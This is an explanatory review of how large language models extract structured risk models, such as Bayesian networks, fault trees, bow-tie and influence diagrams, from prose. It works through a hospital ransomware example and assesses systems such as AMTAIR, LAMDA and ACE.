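# Extracting risk models from text with large language models: what current systems capture and what they miss

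## What a risk model is and what extraction has to recover

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard, meaning a source of danger, leads to harm, usually with a probability for each step. In an early large example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them into an estimate for the whole. Researchers now want similar models for advanced artificial intelligence. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They recommend combining the two, because probabilities alone give an incomplete picture and decision-makers need them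 to weigh a scenario against costs.

Most thinking about AI risk is in policy papers, essays and reports, not structured models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes the work on catastrophic AI risk as still mainly qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to its scenarios or compare them. Extraction means turning the content of a text into a structured model, by hand or by machine. Automated extraction now usually uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to instructions.

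### Two causes and one harm

Suppose a hospital worries about losing its patient records in the coming year. Criminals might get ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) into its network, and the backups might not work. A diagram of this risk has a box for each of the three events and an arrow from each cause to the loss. Each box is a node, which stands for one event or claim. Each arrow is an edge, a directed link from one node to another that it influences or supports. The two causes are the parents of the loss, and the loss is their child.

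Now add numbers, invented here for illustration. Ransomware gets in with probability 0.2, and the backups fail with probability 0.1 whether or not there is an attack. The loss needs four numbers:

| Ransomware gets in | Backups fail | Probability of losing the records |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.70 |
| yes | no | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.01 |
| no | no | 0.001 |

This is a conditional probability table, which lists a node's probabilities for each combination of the states of its parents, the node's direct causes. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain events, each with probabilities that depend on its parents, and in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The probability of any one combination of states for all the nodes is the product of one entry from each node's table. The hospital's overall risk is the sum of the table's rows, each weighted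 by how often it comes up: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.70, plus 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.10, plus two very small terms, which makes about 0.034. The same network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. If the records are gone, the probability that ransomware got in rises from 0.2 to about 0.95.

The missing arrow between the two causes matters as much as the arrows in the drawing, because leaving it out amounts to claiming that an attack makes backup failure no more likely. That claim would be false if attackers went for the backups first. If an attack raises the chance of backup failure from 0.1 to 0.5, the hospital's overall risk rises from 3.4% to about 8.2%, with no change to the table above. An extractor that overlooks an arrow therefore adds an assumption of independence that the author of the text may never have believed.

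The work of filling in the table also grows quickly, because each yes/no parent doubles the number of rows. A yes/no node with k yes/no parents has 2^k rows, and each row needs only one number, because the chance of "no" is whatever remains. That gives 4 numbers for two parents, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to multiply together the number of states of every parent, then multiply by one less than the number of states of the child. If four parents and their child can each be low, medium or high, the table needs 81 × 2 = 162 numbers. Some writers also count the "no" column, which doubles the yes/no total. *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables* (2013), for example, gives 2^(n+1) for n parents.

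Where data are scarce, these numbers come from elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgments from experts, or from language models used in place of experts. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) reports that experts cannot evaluate the combinations when a node has more than three or four parents. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a faster method, designed by researchers who needed many probabilities for a medical model and found the usual methods too slow. It elicited 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. Even at that speed, a single node with ten parents would take an expert five to seven hours.

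Most shortcuts assume that each cause acts on the effect independently of the others. The best known, the "noisy-OR", needs roughly one number per parent. Drury and colleagues think this assumption is usually too rigid for real systems, and the hospital example shows why. The risk of loss is 0.10 with ransomware alone and 0.01 with backup failure alone. When both happen, the risk in the table is 0.70, but treating them as independent gives only about 0.11 because it leaves out the effect of the combination.

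### Arguments and causes

Most authors argue for their views rather than setting them out as causes and effects in order. An argument map is a diagram of which claims support or attack which others. It looks much like a Bayesian network, with boxes and arrows, but the arrows mean something different. *Information Graphs and Their Use for Bayesian Network Graph Construction*, by Wieten, Bex and colleagues, uses fire and smoke as an example. "Fire causes smoke" produces an arrow from fire to smoke, while "smoke is evidence for fire" produces one from smoke to fire, and a person can believe both without contradiction.

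Mixing causal and evidential links leads to wrong inferences. Chaining "a smoke machine causes smoke" with "smoke is evidence for fire" makes the presence of a smoke machine a reason to believe that something is burning. If every arrow instead runs from cause to effect, then once there is smoke, learning that someone has switched on a smoke machine makes fire less likely, because the smoke has another explanation.

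So somebody has to decide the causal direction of each link. In the method Laskey (2013) describes in *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment*, people may argue in whichever direction comes naturally, but the grounds and claim of every argument must be tagged as cause or effect before they go into the network. With arrows from causes to effect, the hospital model needs six numbers (one for each cause and four for the loss). If the arrows keep the evidential direction, from the loss to its two causes, the model needs seven numbers and an extra edge between the causes, because they are not independent once the loss is known. If the modeller forgets that edge, the model gives wrong answers.

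Deciding which kind of link a line represents is often a matter of interpretation, because the people who drew the map never recorded which they meant. Wieten and colleagues discuss a mind map of a murder case, built on a template that the Dutch police use. A line without an arrowhead joins a police report to the claim that a particular suspect did it, and similar lines join two possible motives to the question "Why". On one reading, the analyst began with the police report, concluded that the suspect was guilty and then looked for an explanation, so the two motives compete and support for one weakens the other. On another, the analyst started from testimony about the motives and reasoned forward to the killing, so the motives do not compete. The diagram fits both readings, and only the analyst could say which was meant.

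Automated conversion has the same problem. Meyer's master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), uses the argument-map notation ArgDown but redefines its plus sign, which normally marks support, to mark causal influence. Readers therefore have to reinterpret every link, even though the symbols are unchanged.

### Three targets for one sentence

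Even when the direction of every arrow is settled, the graph an extractor has to recover may represent what the author states, what the author's argument depends on, or what is true of the world.

In a policy text, Jackson and colleagues report that AI may increase the scale and effect of cyberattacks, and they list "lowering the technical barriers to entry for novice actors" as one mechanism. They are stating a short chain in which capable AI systems become available, attackers need less skill, and more attacks succeed.

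Lower barriers lead to more attacks only if some people want to attack and have been held back by lack of skill rather than, say, fear of prosecution. This is an implicit premise, a claim that the argument needs but does not state, and it enters the graph as a second parent of "more attacks succeed". An implicit mechanism is an unstated intermediate step by which a stated cause produces a stated effect. Here, novices would have to gain access to a capable system and get its help, a step that belongs in the middle of the chain.

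The world may differ from both. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses, so more capable AI could also lead to fewer successful attacks. The world may also lack a link that the authors assert. If skill was never the obstacle, lower barriers have almost no effect on the number of attacks. Checking this requires evidence from outside the text. Jackson and colleagues also point out that attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other, and a Bayesian network cannot represent this feedback directly because it has no loops.

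Leaving aside the implicit mechanism and the feedback, and treating every node as a yes/no event, the three graphs come out like this:

| Target | Nodes | Edges | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authors state | AI available; less skill needed; more attacks succeed | 2 | 5 |
| What the argument needs | the same, plus willing novices whom lack of skill holds back | 3 | 8 |
| What is true of the world (one version) | the same, plus defenders who use AI | 5 | 14 |

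The passage could also mislead a careless extractor. Jackson and colleagues write that quantitative modelling "indicates" the effects. In an argument map, an arrow would run from the modelling to the claim it supports. Copying that arrow into a causal model would wrongly make the research a cause of cyberattacks.

A language model makes the three targets harder to keep apart because it already knows a lot about the world. Asked for the stated graph, it may add the defenders. The addition may well be correct, but a reader who takes the graph for a summary of that line will think the line mentions them. A correct edge is also weak evidence that the language model read the text well. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which athletes spend extra time at the training facility, coaches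 notice better attitudes and results exceed expectations. No sentence states a cause, yet people readily infer that practice improves both confidence and performance. A language model could get the same edges from the passage or from its training data, and the output would look identical. Provenance, a record linking each part of a risk model to the passage or source it came from, is therefore important because it at least lets a reader see which edges have a supporting sentence.

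### Scoring an extraction

To measure an extractor, researchers compare its graph with a reference graph, usually one that people made. Precision is the share of extracted items that match the reference. Recall is the share of reference items that the extractor found. If the reference has 10 edges and the extractor returns 8, of which 6 match, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. If the extractor returned only one edge and it was correct, precision would be 1.0 and recall 0.1. Their ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

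Saklad and colleagues had people copy causal diagrams out of academic papers, then had a second annotator redo 37 of them, with 879 edges in all. The first copies lacked 22 of these edges and contained 5 that did not belong, which gives a precision of 857/862 = 0.994, a recall of 857/879 = 0.975 and an F1 of 0.984. These scores measure how reliably careful people transcribe a diagram. Language models that had to rebuild the diagrams from the papers' prose did far worse.

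A score means little unless we know which target the reference represents. Suppose an extractor returns the middle graph in the table above, which has three edges. Against the stated graph, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, for an F1 of 0.80. Against the graph of the world, its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/5, for an F1 of 0.75. Against the graph the argument needs, its F1 is 1.

In the benchmark by Saklad and colleagues, for example, the references are diagrams that the papers' own authors drew, and only 87.7% of the nodes in them appear in the accompanying text. An extractor that kept strictly to the text would therefore miss some nodes. For precision, however, an item counts as correct if either the diagram or the text supports it, so precision and recall are measured against somewhat different standards.

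### Models built by hand

Before language models could attempt to extract risk models from text, people did it by reading. The best-known effort on AI risk is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR. It grew out of a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, whose arrows stood for flows of evidence or loose relations, not strict implication. Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, extended the diagram through a wide literature review and conversations with experts. Their model covers analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, the routes to high-level machine intelligence and the speed of its progress, safety research, and how people might lose control. The project aimed to show where people disagree and how those disagreements affect one another.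 An arrow in MTAIR, as in the earlier diagram, means that information about one node changes the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second.

The team worked in Analytica, a visual modelling program. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by the program's maker, describes seven researchers who drew the diagrams in a first phase and left the probabilities to a second, which was still under way. Meyer's account in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, makes the project sound further along, with probabilities already elicited. In the same chapter, Meyer estimates 200 to 400 expert-hours for each model, based on team reports and the complexity of the models. The estimate includes elicitation and validation, so it covers some work that MTAIR had apparently only begun, but the order of magnitude still seems plausible. Meyer adds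 that updating a finished model meant rebuilding most of it, in a field where influential new arguments appear every month.

The main argument for automation is the time that manual extraction takes. Meyer's own system, AMTAIR, uses a language model to read the text, and Meyer says it reduces weeks of manual work to minutes of computation. That time excludes human review, in which a person checks, corrects or approves a model's output before anyone uses it. Meyer reports that in the first attempt, half the nodes were subtly wrong and several causal links pointed backward. Running the program again, Meyer adds, produced a different structure.

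## Choosing the form of the model and building the pipeline

AMTAIR produces Bayesian networks, but a pipeline can produce several other forms of model, and its designer has to choose one before writing any prompts. Each form can represent only some kinds of content, so the choice partly determines what the extraction will lose.

| Form | What it can express | What it drops | Texts that suit it |
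|---|---|---|---|
| Argument map | Claims, the reasons for them and the objections | Causal direction, probabilities | Essays and debates |
| Causal chain | One route from hazard to harm | Other causes, routes that join or split | Scenarios, accounts of single incidents |
| Bayesian network | Several causes acting together, with a probability for each combination | Feedback loops, the author's reasons | Reports on the causes of a well-defined outcome |
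| Influence diagram | The same, plus someone's options and how much each outcome matters | Feedback loops, the author's reasons | Policy option papers, planning meetings |
| Bow-tie diagram | One critical event, its causes and consequences, and the barriers on each side | How causes combine, anything unconnected to that event | Safety documents that list failures and safeguards |
| Fault tree | The combinations of failures that are enough to cause one event | Partial influences, what happens after the event | Engineering descriptions of systems with known parts |

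The hospital example shows how much the choice of form can matter. As a causal chain, the risk runs from ransomware getting in, to locked files, to lost records. Once ransomware is in, the chance of loss is 0.16 (0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.10), so the chain gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.16 = 3.2%, close to the network's 3.4%. But the chain has no node for the backups, so the hospital cannot use it to estimate the value of better backups.

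A fault tree puts the unwanted event at the top and joins the failures below it with gates. Under an AND gate the event happens only if all the failures happen, and under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Suppose a report contains the warning "ransomware and backup failure could cost us the records", and the two failures are independent, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The AND and OR trees for this sentence have the same nodes and links, but the risk of losing the records is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% with an AND gate and 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% with an OR gate.

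Gates also seem to be harder for language models to recover than nodes or links. In *LLM-Based Retrieval-Augmented Construction of Dynamic Master Logic Models for System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a close relative of the fault tree, which shows what has to work for a system to do its job. They gave it documents about the emergency cooling system of a decommissioned nuclear plant and compared the result with a model built by hand. GPT-4o identified the system's goals and functions almost perfectly. It also got most links right, and it missed links more often than it added false ones. It was less accurate at choosing between AND and OR gates, which Marandi and colleagues attribute to the need to work out how components interact as well as which ones exist. They tested only one system, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

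A bow-tie diagram has one critical event in the middle, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Barriers on the left prevent the event, and barriers on the right limit the damage. According to Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh, in *ACE*, the form first appeared in a 1979 report from the chemical company ICI, and Royal Dutch Shell formalised it after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. In the hospital's bow-tie, the critical event would be ransomware getting in. Staff training would be a barrier on the left and the backups a barrier on the right. Safety staff would recognise the diagram at once. But the hospital can lose its records without any attack if its backups fail, and this needs a second bow-tie.

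An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node, decision nodes and utility nodes (PyAgrum documentation, *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS*). Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy write in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* that the form dates from the mid-1970s and has become a de facto standard for representing Bayesian decision problems. Suppose that losing the records would cost the hospital $10 million, and that offline backups would cut the chance of backup failure from 0.1 to 0.01. The risk of loss falls from 3.4% to 2.2%, which saves about $114,000 a year on average, so the hospital should buy the offline backups if they cost less than that. With a plain Bayesian network, someone can change the 0.1 by hand and read off the new risk, but the network does not include the price of the backups.

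AMTAIR treats policies in the second way. Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* sketches a rule that requires safety certification before anyone deploys an AI system. In the model, the rule lowers the probability of deploying a misaligned system from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%. The model omits the cost of certification.

Among these forms, only the argument map records an author's reasons. The hospital's IT manager might argue that the backups will work because last month's test went well, and a colleague might object that the test covered only one server. An argument map can include both remarks. In a Bayesian network, they could at most change the 0.1 probability of backup failure, and a reader would see only the number.

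Some forms convert into others mechanically. A causal chain is a Bayesian network in which every node has at most one parent, and a fault tree is one whose gate tables contain only zeros and ones. Turning an argument map into a causal form takes judgment about the direction of each link. Moving to a richer form also takes information that the text may not contain. If a report describes only one path from attack to loss, most of the numbers for a network with four parents per node have to come from elsewhere, in practice from the language model. It therefore seems sensible to start with the simplest form that can represent what the text states, and to add anything further in a separate, labelled step.

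### How AMTAIR turns a text into a network

AMTAIR, which Meyer published in May 2025, has five stages: text preparation, extraction, conversion to a table, network construction and display. A language model (GPT-4 or Claude) does the extraction, which can differ from run to run. Ordinary code does the conversion and the calculations, so those steps give the same output for the same input.

Text preparation converts PDFs and blog posts to one format, records the author, date and citations, and selects the passages that contain arguments, leaving out literature reviews and acknowledgments.

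In the extraction stage, the language model first writes down the structure in ArgDown, the argument-map notation that Meyer adapted to causes. The hospital example would look like this:

```
[Records_Lost]: The hospital loses its patient records. {"instantiations": ["lost_TRUE", "lost_FALSE"]}
  + [Ransomware]: Ransomware gets into the network. {"instantiations": ["ransomware_TRUE", "ransomware_FALSE"]}
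  + [Backups_Fail]: The backups do not work. {"instantiations": ["backups_fail_TRUE", "backups_fail_FALSE"]}
```

Each line has a node's name, a short description and its possible states. Causes are indented beneath their effect, and a cause of two effects appears under both. The code that reads these lines identifies parents and children from the indentation alone. It treats plus and minus signs the same, although in ordinary ArgDown a minus marks an attack on a claim. So if "staff training" sits under "ransomware gets in", it counts as a parent just as "phishing emails" would, and only the probabilities can show that training makes an attack less likely. This is normal for a Bayesian network, but a person who checks only the structure will not see which causes raise a risk and which reduce it.

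A single long prompt has the language model survey the document, list the variables, decide what causes what, write the ArgDown and then check its own output. Its instructions are to keep the author's terms, not to improve the argument, and to "capture feedback loops if present (though they must be represented as DAGs)". DAGs are directed acyclic graphs, which cannot contain loops, so the model has to leave out or redirect one of the arrows in a feedback loop. For example, an arms race in which each side's progress speeds up the other's would become a one-way influence.

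An early version of the prompt, printed in the appendix *Prompt Engineering*, limited extraction to claims "explicitly made in the text". Meyer found that node names were inconsistent, that implicit relationships caused problems and that the model confused claims with background information. The next version and the final prompt target the implicit causal model instead. This change moved extraction from what an author states toward what the argument requires. ArgDown has no way to mark the difference, so stated and inferred nodes look alike in the output.

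Once the structure exists, code generates the probability questions it implies, such as "What is the probability of losing the records if ransomware gets in and the backups fail?" It generates more questions than necessary because it covers both the "yes" and the "no" probability in every case, as well as each node's overall probability. Meyer's smallest example, a three-node network about wet grass, produces 18 questions, although seven probabilities would be enough to specify it.

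The language model then answers the questions, and its prompt asks it to estimate the probabilities, which is a different task from finding them in the text. The answers go into an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. For the top node of the hospital example, leaving out the "no" entries from the conditional part, it would read:

```
[Records_Lost]: The hospital loses its patient records. {
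  "instantiations": ["lost_TRUE", "lost_FALSE"],
  "priors": {"p(lost_TRUE)": "0.034", "p(lost_FALSE)": "0.966"},
  "posteriors": {
    "p(lost_TRUE|ransomware_TRUE, backups_fail_TRUE)": "0.70",
    "p(lost_TRUE|ransomware_TRUE, backups_fail_FALSE)": "0.10",
    "p(lost_TRUE|ransomware_FALSE, backups_fail_TRUE)": "0.01",
    "p(lost_TRUE|ransomware_FALSE, backups_fail_FALSE)": "0.001"
  }
}
```

BayesDown's labels are a little misleading. Its "priors" are a node's overall probabilities, and its "posteriors" are the entries of the node's conditional probability table, although "posterior" usually means a probability updated on evidence. The overall probability of 0.034 can be calculated from the table and the probabilities of the two causes, so BayesDown stores the same information twice. If the language model writes both, they can disagree, as they do in some of AMTAIR's published networks.

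The remaining code turns the BayesDown text into a table with one row per node, checks for loops and builds the network. It also fills in missing probabilities by assuming maximum uncertainty, which means 0.5 for a yes/no node. Meyer calls these estimates conservative, but for rare events they aren't. The hospital's smallest entry is the 0.001 probability of losing the records with no attack and working backups. If that entry were missing and the code used 0.5 instead, the overall risk would rise from 3.4% to 39%.

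The display is an interactive diagram in which a reader can hover over a node for its description or click on it for the full table. Nodes are coloured from red for improbable to green for probable, even when the event is harmful. Meyer estimates that exact calculation is practical up to roughly 30 or 40 nodes, and larger networks need approximate methods.

Meyer gives several reasons for separating structure from probability. People tend to ask what affects what before they ask how likely things are. An expert can check the arrows without judging a hundred numbers. A missing node and a slightly wrong number need different repairs. The numbers for the same structure can also come from the text, experts or prediction markets. Meyer adds that researchers started using the ArgDown files without any probabilities.

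These are good reasons, as long as someone checks the structure before adding the numbers. The code generates its questions from the structure, so if the language model leaves out the backups, no question will cover them, and the finished network will still look complete.

### What AMTAIR tested

Meyer ran the system on two main examples. In the smaller one, rain and a sprinkler each make the grass wet, and people rarely run the sprinkler when it rains. The system found the right three nodes and three edges. But the passage contains no numbers, and all but one of the table entries in the finished network are the standard textbook figures for this example. The test shows that the stages work together, but it is weak evidence of how well the system extracts information from text.

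The larger example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity. AMTAIR produced a network with 23 nodes, 29 edges and six levels of causes, and more than 100 probability questions. At most half of those questions concern independent numbers, because the code generates separate questions for "yes" and "no". The language model used Carlsmith's estimates where he gives them and supplied its own values elsewhere, but BayesDown does not mark which values came from the model.

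Meyer compared AMTAIR's Carlsmith network with versions that two people made by hand, and reports "high agreement on core relationships" and probabilities within the range of the human readings. The comparison has no precision or recall figures, and the range is easy to fall within if the two readers' probabilities differ widely.

Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, whom the thesis describes as experienced in formal logic and argument analysis, each extracted a model from *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), who argue that existing AI could add to existential risk indirectly, for instance by worsening relations between states or compromising political decisions. Each extraction took four to six hours. The chapter reports near-perfect agreement on the core nodes and their relationships, but the probabilities differed by as much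 as 30 percentage points. For example, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", and Meyer thinks a reasonable reader could assign this a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

The agreement on structure is hard to verify. The appendix *Bucknall Case Study* prints the hand-made structure twice, and the two versions match word for word, including the descriptions, except for stray quotation marks and "Cooperations" for "Corporations". They are probably copies of one extraction, so there is nothing to compare. In another appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, Meyer writes that reasonable experts disagree about the fundamental structure of arguments, which fits poorly with near-perfect agreement. Two readers of one paper are too few to settle the matter.

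The gap in probabilities is easier to believe. The printed structure has 15 nodes and 20 edges, and its top node, existential risk, has six parents. If every node is yes/no, that node alone needs 64 probabilities and the whole network needs 108. The paper gives few explicit probabilities, so the reader has to supply most of them.

The extractors also faced choices that more care would not have removed. They kept relations between states as one node because they thought splitting it into mechanisms would make the model less coherent. They had to decide whether AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens causes a stable repressive regime or is part of the definition of one. Both had trouble with feedback between AI development and geopolitics.

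The chapter says that AMTAIR processed the Bucknall paper in under two minutes, but the appendix says only that it "would" do so. Elsewhere Meyer estimates that going from document to diagram takes two to five minutes for a typical AI safety argument. Even five minutes is about 50 times faster than four hours of human work, not counting time to review the result.

Neither the chapter nor the appendix scores AMTAIR's extraction of the Bucknall paper against the human versions. Much of the results summary is hypothetical. It begins with the claim that preliminary assessments "would likely reveal several patterns", and its figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is the level at which Meyer thinks the system would be useful, not a measured result. The adversarial tests in the thesis chapter *Discussion*, such as feeding the system contradictory or circular arguments, are also proposals. Meyer recommends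 AMTAIR for research with expert oversight and for well-structured arguments, and advises caution with politically contentious texts, which would include much of the writing on AI policy.

### LAMDA and ACE

*LAMDA*, short for "large language model as decision analyst", describes a workflow that builds influence diagrams. The workflow prompts a language model for the elements of the diagram, checks them and regenerates any output that has a problem. AMTAIR also has checks between its stages, but LAMDA's developers ran a more formal evaluation that compared the whole workflow with simpler alternatives. On a new data set they assembled of typical decision problems under risk, LAMDA made better decisions than language models working alone or standard techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.

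This tests whether the diagram is useful, but a useful diagram may not be faithful to the text. In the hospital example, any diagram in which offline backups save more than they cost will recommend buying them, even if half its other arrows are wrong. Good decisions are therefore only indirect evidence that the language model represented the problem correctly.

The developers also applied LAMDA to discussions in which groups of disease-control experts considered a hypothetical pandemic. These discussions suit an influence diagram better than most risk reports do, because the participants talk about what they could do and what they would like to avoid. A conference version of *LAMDA* adds a step that combines opinions from several sources. The developers still expect people to review and refine the diagrams.

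ACE ("automating causal extraction") produces bow-tie diagrams from failure mode and effects analyses, which are engineering documents that list how each part can fail, why, and with what result. Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) built three pipelines. One searches a text version of the analysis table for the relevant rows, one converts an image of the table into text, and one has a vision model describe the image for a smaller language model. They ran each pipeline with three small open models of seven or eight billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen-2.5 and LLaMA-3).

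For scoring, an expert used a US Navy reliability handbook to draw reference bow-ties for three mechanical components (a sensor, a valve assembly and a shaft). A node counted as matched if its label was close enough in meaning to the reference label. Venkatesh and colleagues then tested the same six combinations of model and prompt on ordinary prose about a seal, and five experts rated the results from 1 to 5.

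| Model and prompt | Node F1, tables | Edge F1, tables | Accuracy rating, prose (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, step by step, strict | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2.4 |
| LLaMA-3, direct, strict | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, step by step, medium | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Mistral, direct, strict | 0.91 | 0.90 | 2.6 |
| Mistral, step by step, medium | 0.86 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, direct, medium | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.2 |

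The scores on tables are high, but the tables already have columns for failures, causes and effects, so the task is close to transcription. These six combinations were also the best two for each model in an earlier round, apparently on the same three components, which would inflate their scores. Edge scores fell faster than node scores because a model that misses a node also misses all its links. On the shaft, Qwen-2.5 with the direct prompt missed the critical event and scored 0.80 for nodes but 0.44 for edges.

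When given prose, the models often mislabelled a cause as the critical event, invented barriers or split one expert diagram into several. One produced a node about damage to shafts, and a reviewer pointed out that "a dynamic seal does not contain a shaft". Part of the difficulty was that the text contained so little on barriers and consequences that even the expert could not complete the right-hand side of the bow-tie. The models were also very small by the standards of late 2026, and a current one would probably do better. Still, most writing on AI risk is prose, so the ratings in the last column are a better guide to what to expect than the F1 scores.

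### Prompts, schemas and quotations

Few studies directly compare one prompt with several. In ACE, the pipeline with two models did no better than the others once the prompts were equal. LAMDA's advantage over a language model alone is evidence for verification, though it concerns decisions. The main argument for several prompts is that a person or a program can catch an error between steps, before it spreads. Marandi and colleagues built their nuclear model one layer at a time, from goals down to components, and checked each layer before starting the next. ACE works in a single pass, and Venkatesh and colleagues list its inability to repair a missing role as a limitation. However, extra prompts cost money, and splitting a task has little benefit if the intermediate results won't be checked.

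The evidence for a fixed schema, a set list of fields that the output must fill, is stronger. When Venkatesh and colleagues varied the strictness of the prompt and two settings that control randomness, strictness accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores. When they also varied the prompt type and the pipeline, strictness still had the largest influence on edges. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the results worse, and Mistral's edge score fell to zero. With fixed settings, the output was identical across ten runs, unlike AMTAIR's, though small models given clean tables and rigid prompts have little room to vary. A strict prompt does not guarantee usable output. In an earlier test of eight models on four short texts, 12 of the 32 outputs were plain text that could not be parsed as JSON, a standard data format.

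A schema with no way to record that something is absent can lead a model to fill the gap. One of ACE's prompts told the model to write "Mechanism" if it found none in the text, and Venkatesh and colleagues think this encouraged the models to fill roles that the expert had left empty. A system can also fill gaps by design. In *A Large Language Model-based Method for Standardizing Heterogeneous Risk Registers*, Marchetti, Varshney and colleagues (2026) convert risk registers, which list an organisation's risks and who is responsible for them, into one standard table. Code copies the fields that a spreadsheet states outright, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 handles the rest in narrow tasks. If a register names no owner for a risk, the prompt tells the model to infer "a reasonable role title". The method as described does not mark which owners the model inferred.

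Marchetti and colleagues won a competition with this system, scoring 90 out of 100 on five registers with 110 entries. They describe that as about 90% accuracy, but 40% of the score came from experts ranking the competing systems, so it is not the percentage of fields that were correct. One of the prompts also contains reference answers for entries in the test registers, including a turbine entry that the paper presents as a sample result. Dividing the work between code and a language model still looks right, because the model cannot alter text that code copies.

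AMTAIR's prompt suggests a compromise between free text and a schema, because it has the model analyse the document in its own words before producing ArgDown. A designer could keep that analysis, which may record why the model drew an arrow, and add a permitted value for "not stated in the text".

The designer must also decide whether each item has to carry a quotation from the source. Neither ArgDown nor BayesDown, as AMTAIR uses them, has a field for one. In *Discussion*, Meyer writes that users can always trace the model back to the source text. But the format keeps only a description in the language model's words, so the reader has to find the passage. Marandi and colleagues have the language model work from retrieved passages, which makes each step easier to trace.

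Exact quotations are easy to check, because a simple search can confirm that the words occur in the document, but it cannot confirm that they support the node. The material for ACE's node about shafts came from elsewhere in the source, so a quotation for it might well have passed the search, and only someone who read the passage in context would have noticed that it concerned a different component. Each quotation should therefore come with its location. Unstated premises have no quotation, so if the schema requires one, the model has to drop the premise or attach a passage that does not support it. Allowing a label such as "inferred" avoids both problems. Edges need their own quotations, because one passage that mentions ransomware and another that mentions failed backups do not show that the author thought one led to the other.

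## Extracting the claims and causal links a text states

Recovering what an author states takes four steps. The extractor finds the claims, sorts them by kind, works out what expressions such as "this approach" refer to, and links the claims to one another. An invented passage about the hospital's problem shows what can go wrong:

> Many hospitals let outside suppliers log in to their networks. This practice may make ransomware attacks more likely. Paying a ransom does not reduce the risk of a second attack. Hospitals should therefore keep an offline copy of their records, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

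The passage has four sentences but five claims, because the last sentence makes a recommendation and gives a reason for it. An extractor that returns one claim per sentence may keep the recommendation and lose the reason, which is the part that belongs in a causal graph.

"This practice" means letting suppliers log in, so the extractor has to name the node from the previous sentence. Pipelines often split long documents into chunks, and if a split falls between these two sentences, the language model has to guess what the practice is. Some pipelines overlap chunks for this reason. The extractor also has to treat "ransomware attacks" and "an attack" as one node and "a second attack" as a separate event.

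| Words in the passage | Kind of claim | Entry in a causal graph | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let outside suppliers log in" | Fact | Node: supplier logins | Leaving it out as background |
| "may make ransomware attacks more likely" | Hedged cause | Supplier logins → attack (raises; "may") | Dropping the hedge |
| "does not reduce the risk of a second attack" | Denied cause | No arrow, but a record of the denial | Drawing an arrow from payment to second attack |
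| "should therefore keep an offline copy" | Recommendation | None | Recording it as something hospitals already do |
| "limits the damage when an attack succeeds" | Cause | Offline copy → damage (lowers); attack → damage (raises) | Losing it behind the recommendation |

The word "may" could mean that supplier logins lead to attacks in some hospitals, or that the author is unsure whether they ever do. Neither reading gives a probability. The extractor can copy "may" into a separate field, so that whoever assigns a probability later can see how confident the author was. If the word is dropped, the link looks as firm as the one between offline copies and damage, which the author states without a hedge.

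The denial is harder to store because a Bayesian network has no arrow between two events both when the author denies a link and when the author never considered one. It therefore needs a separate record. The denial also does not rule out that paying a ransom could raise the risk of a second attack by showing that the hospital pays.

The word "therefore" joins the point about ransoms to the recommendation. In an argument map that is an arrow, because one claim supports the other. In a causal graph it is nothing, and an extractor that treats "therefore" as a sign of cause would conclude that the failure of ransom payments makes hospitals keep offline copies. (The argument also has an unstated premise, perhaps that hospitals would otherwise rely on paying.)

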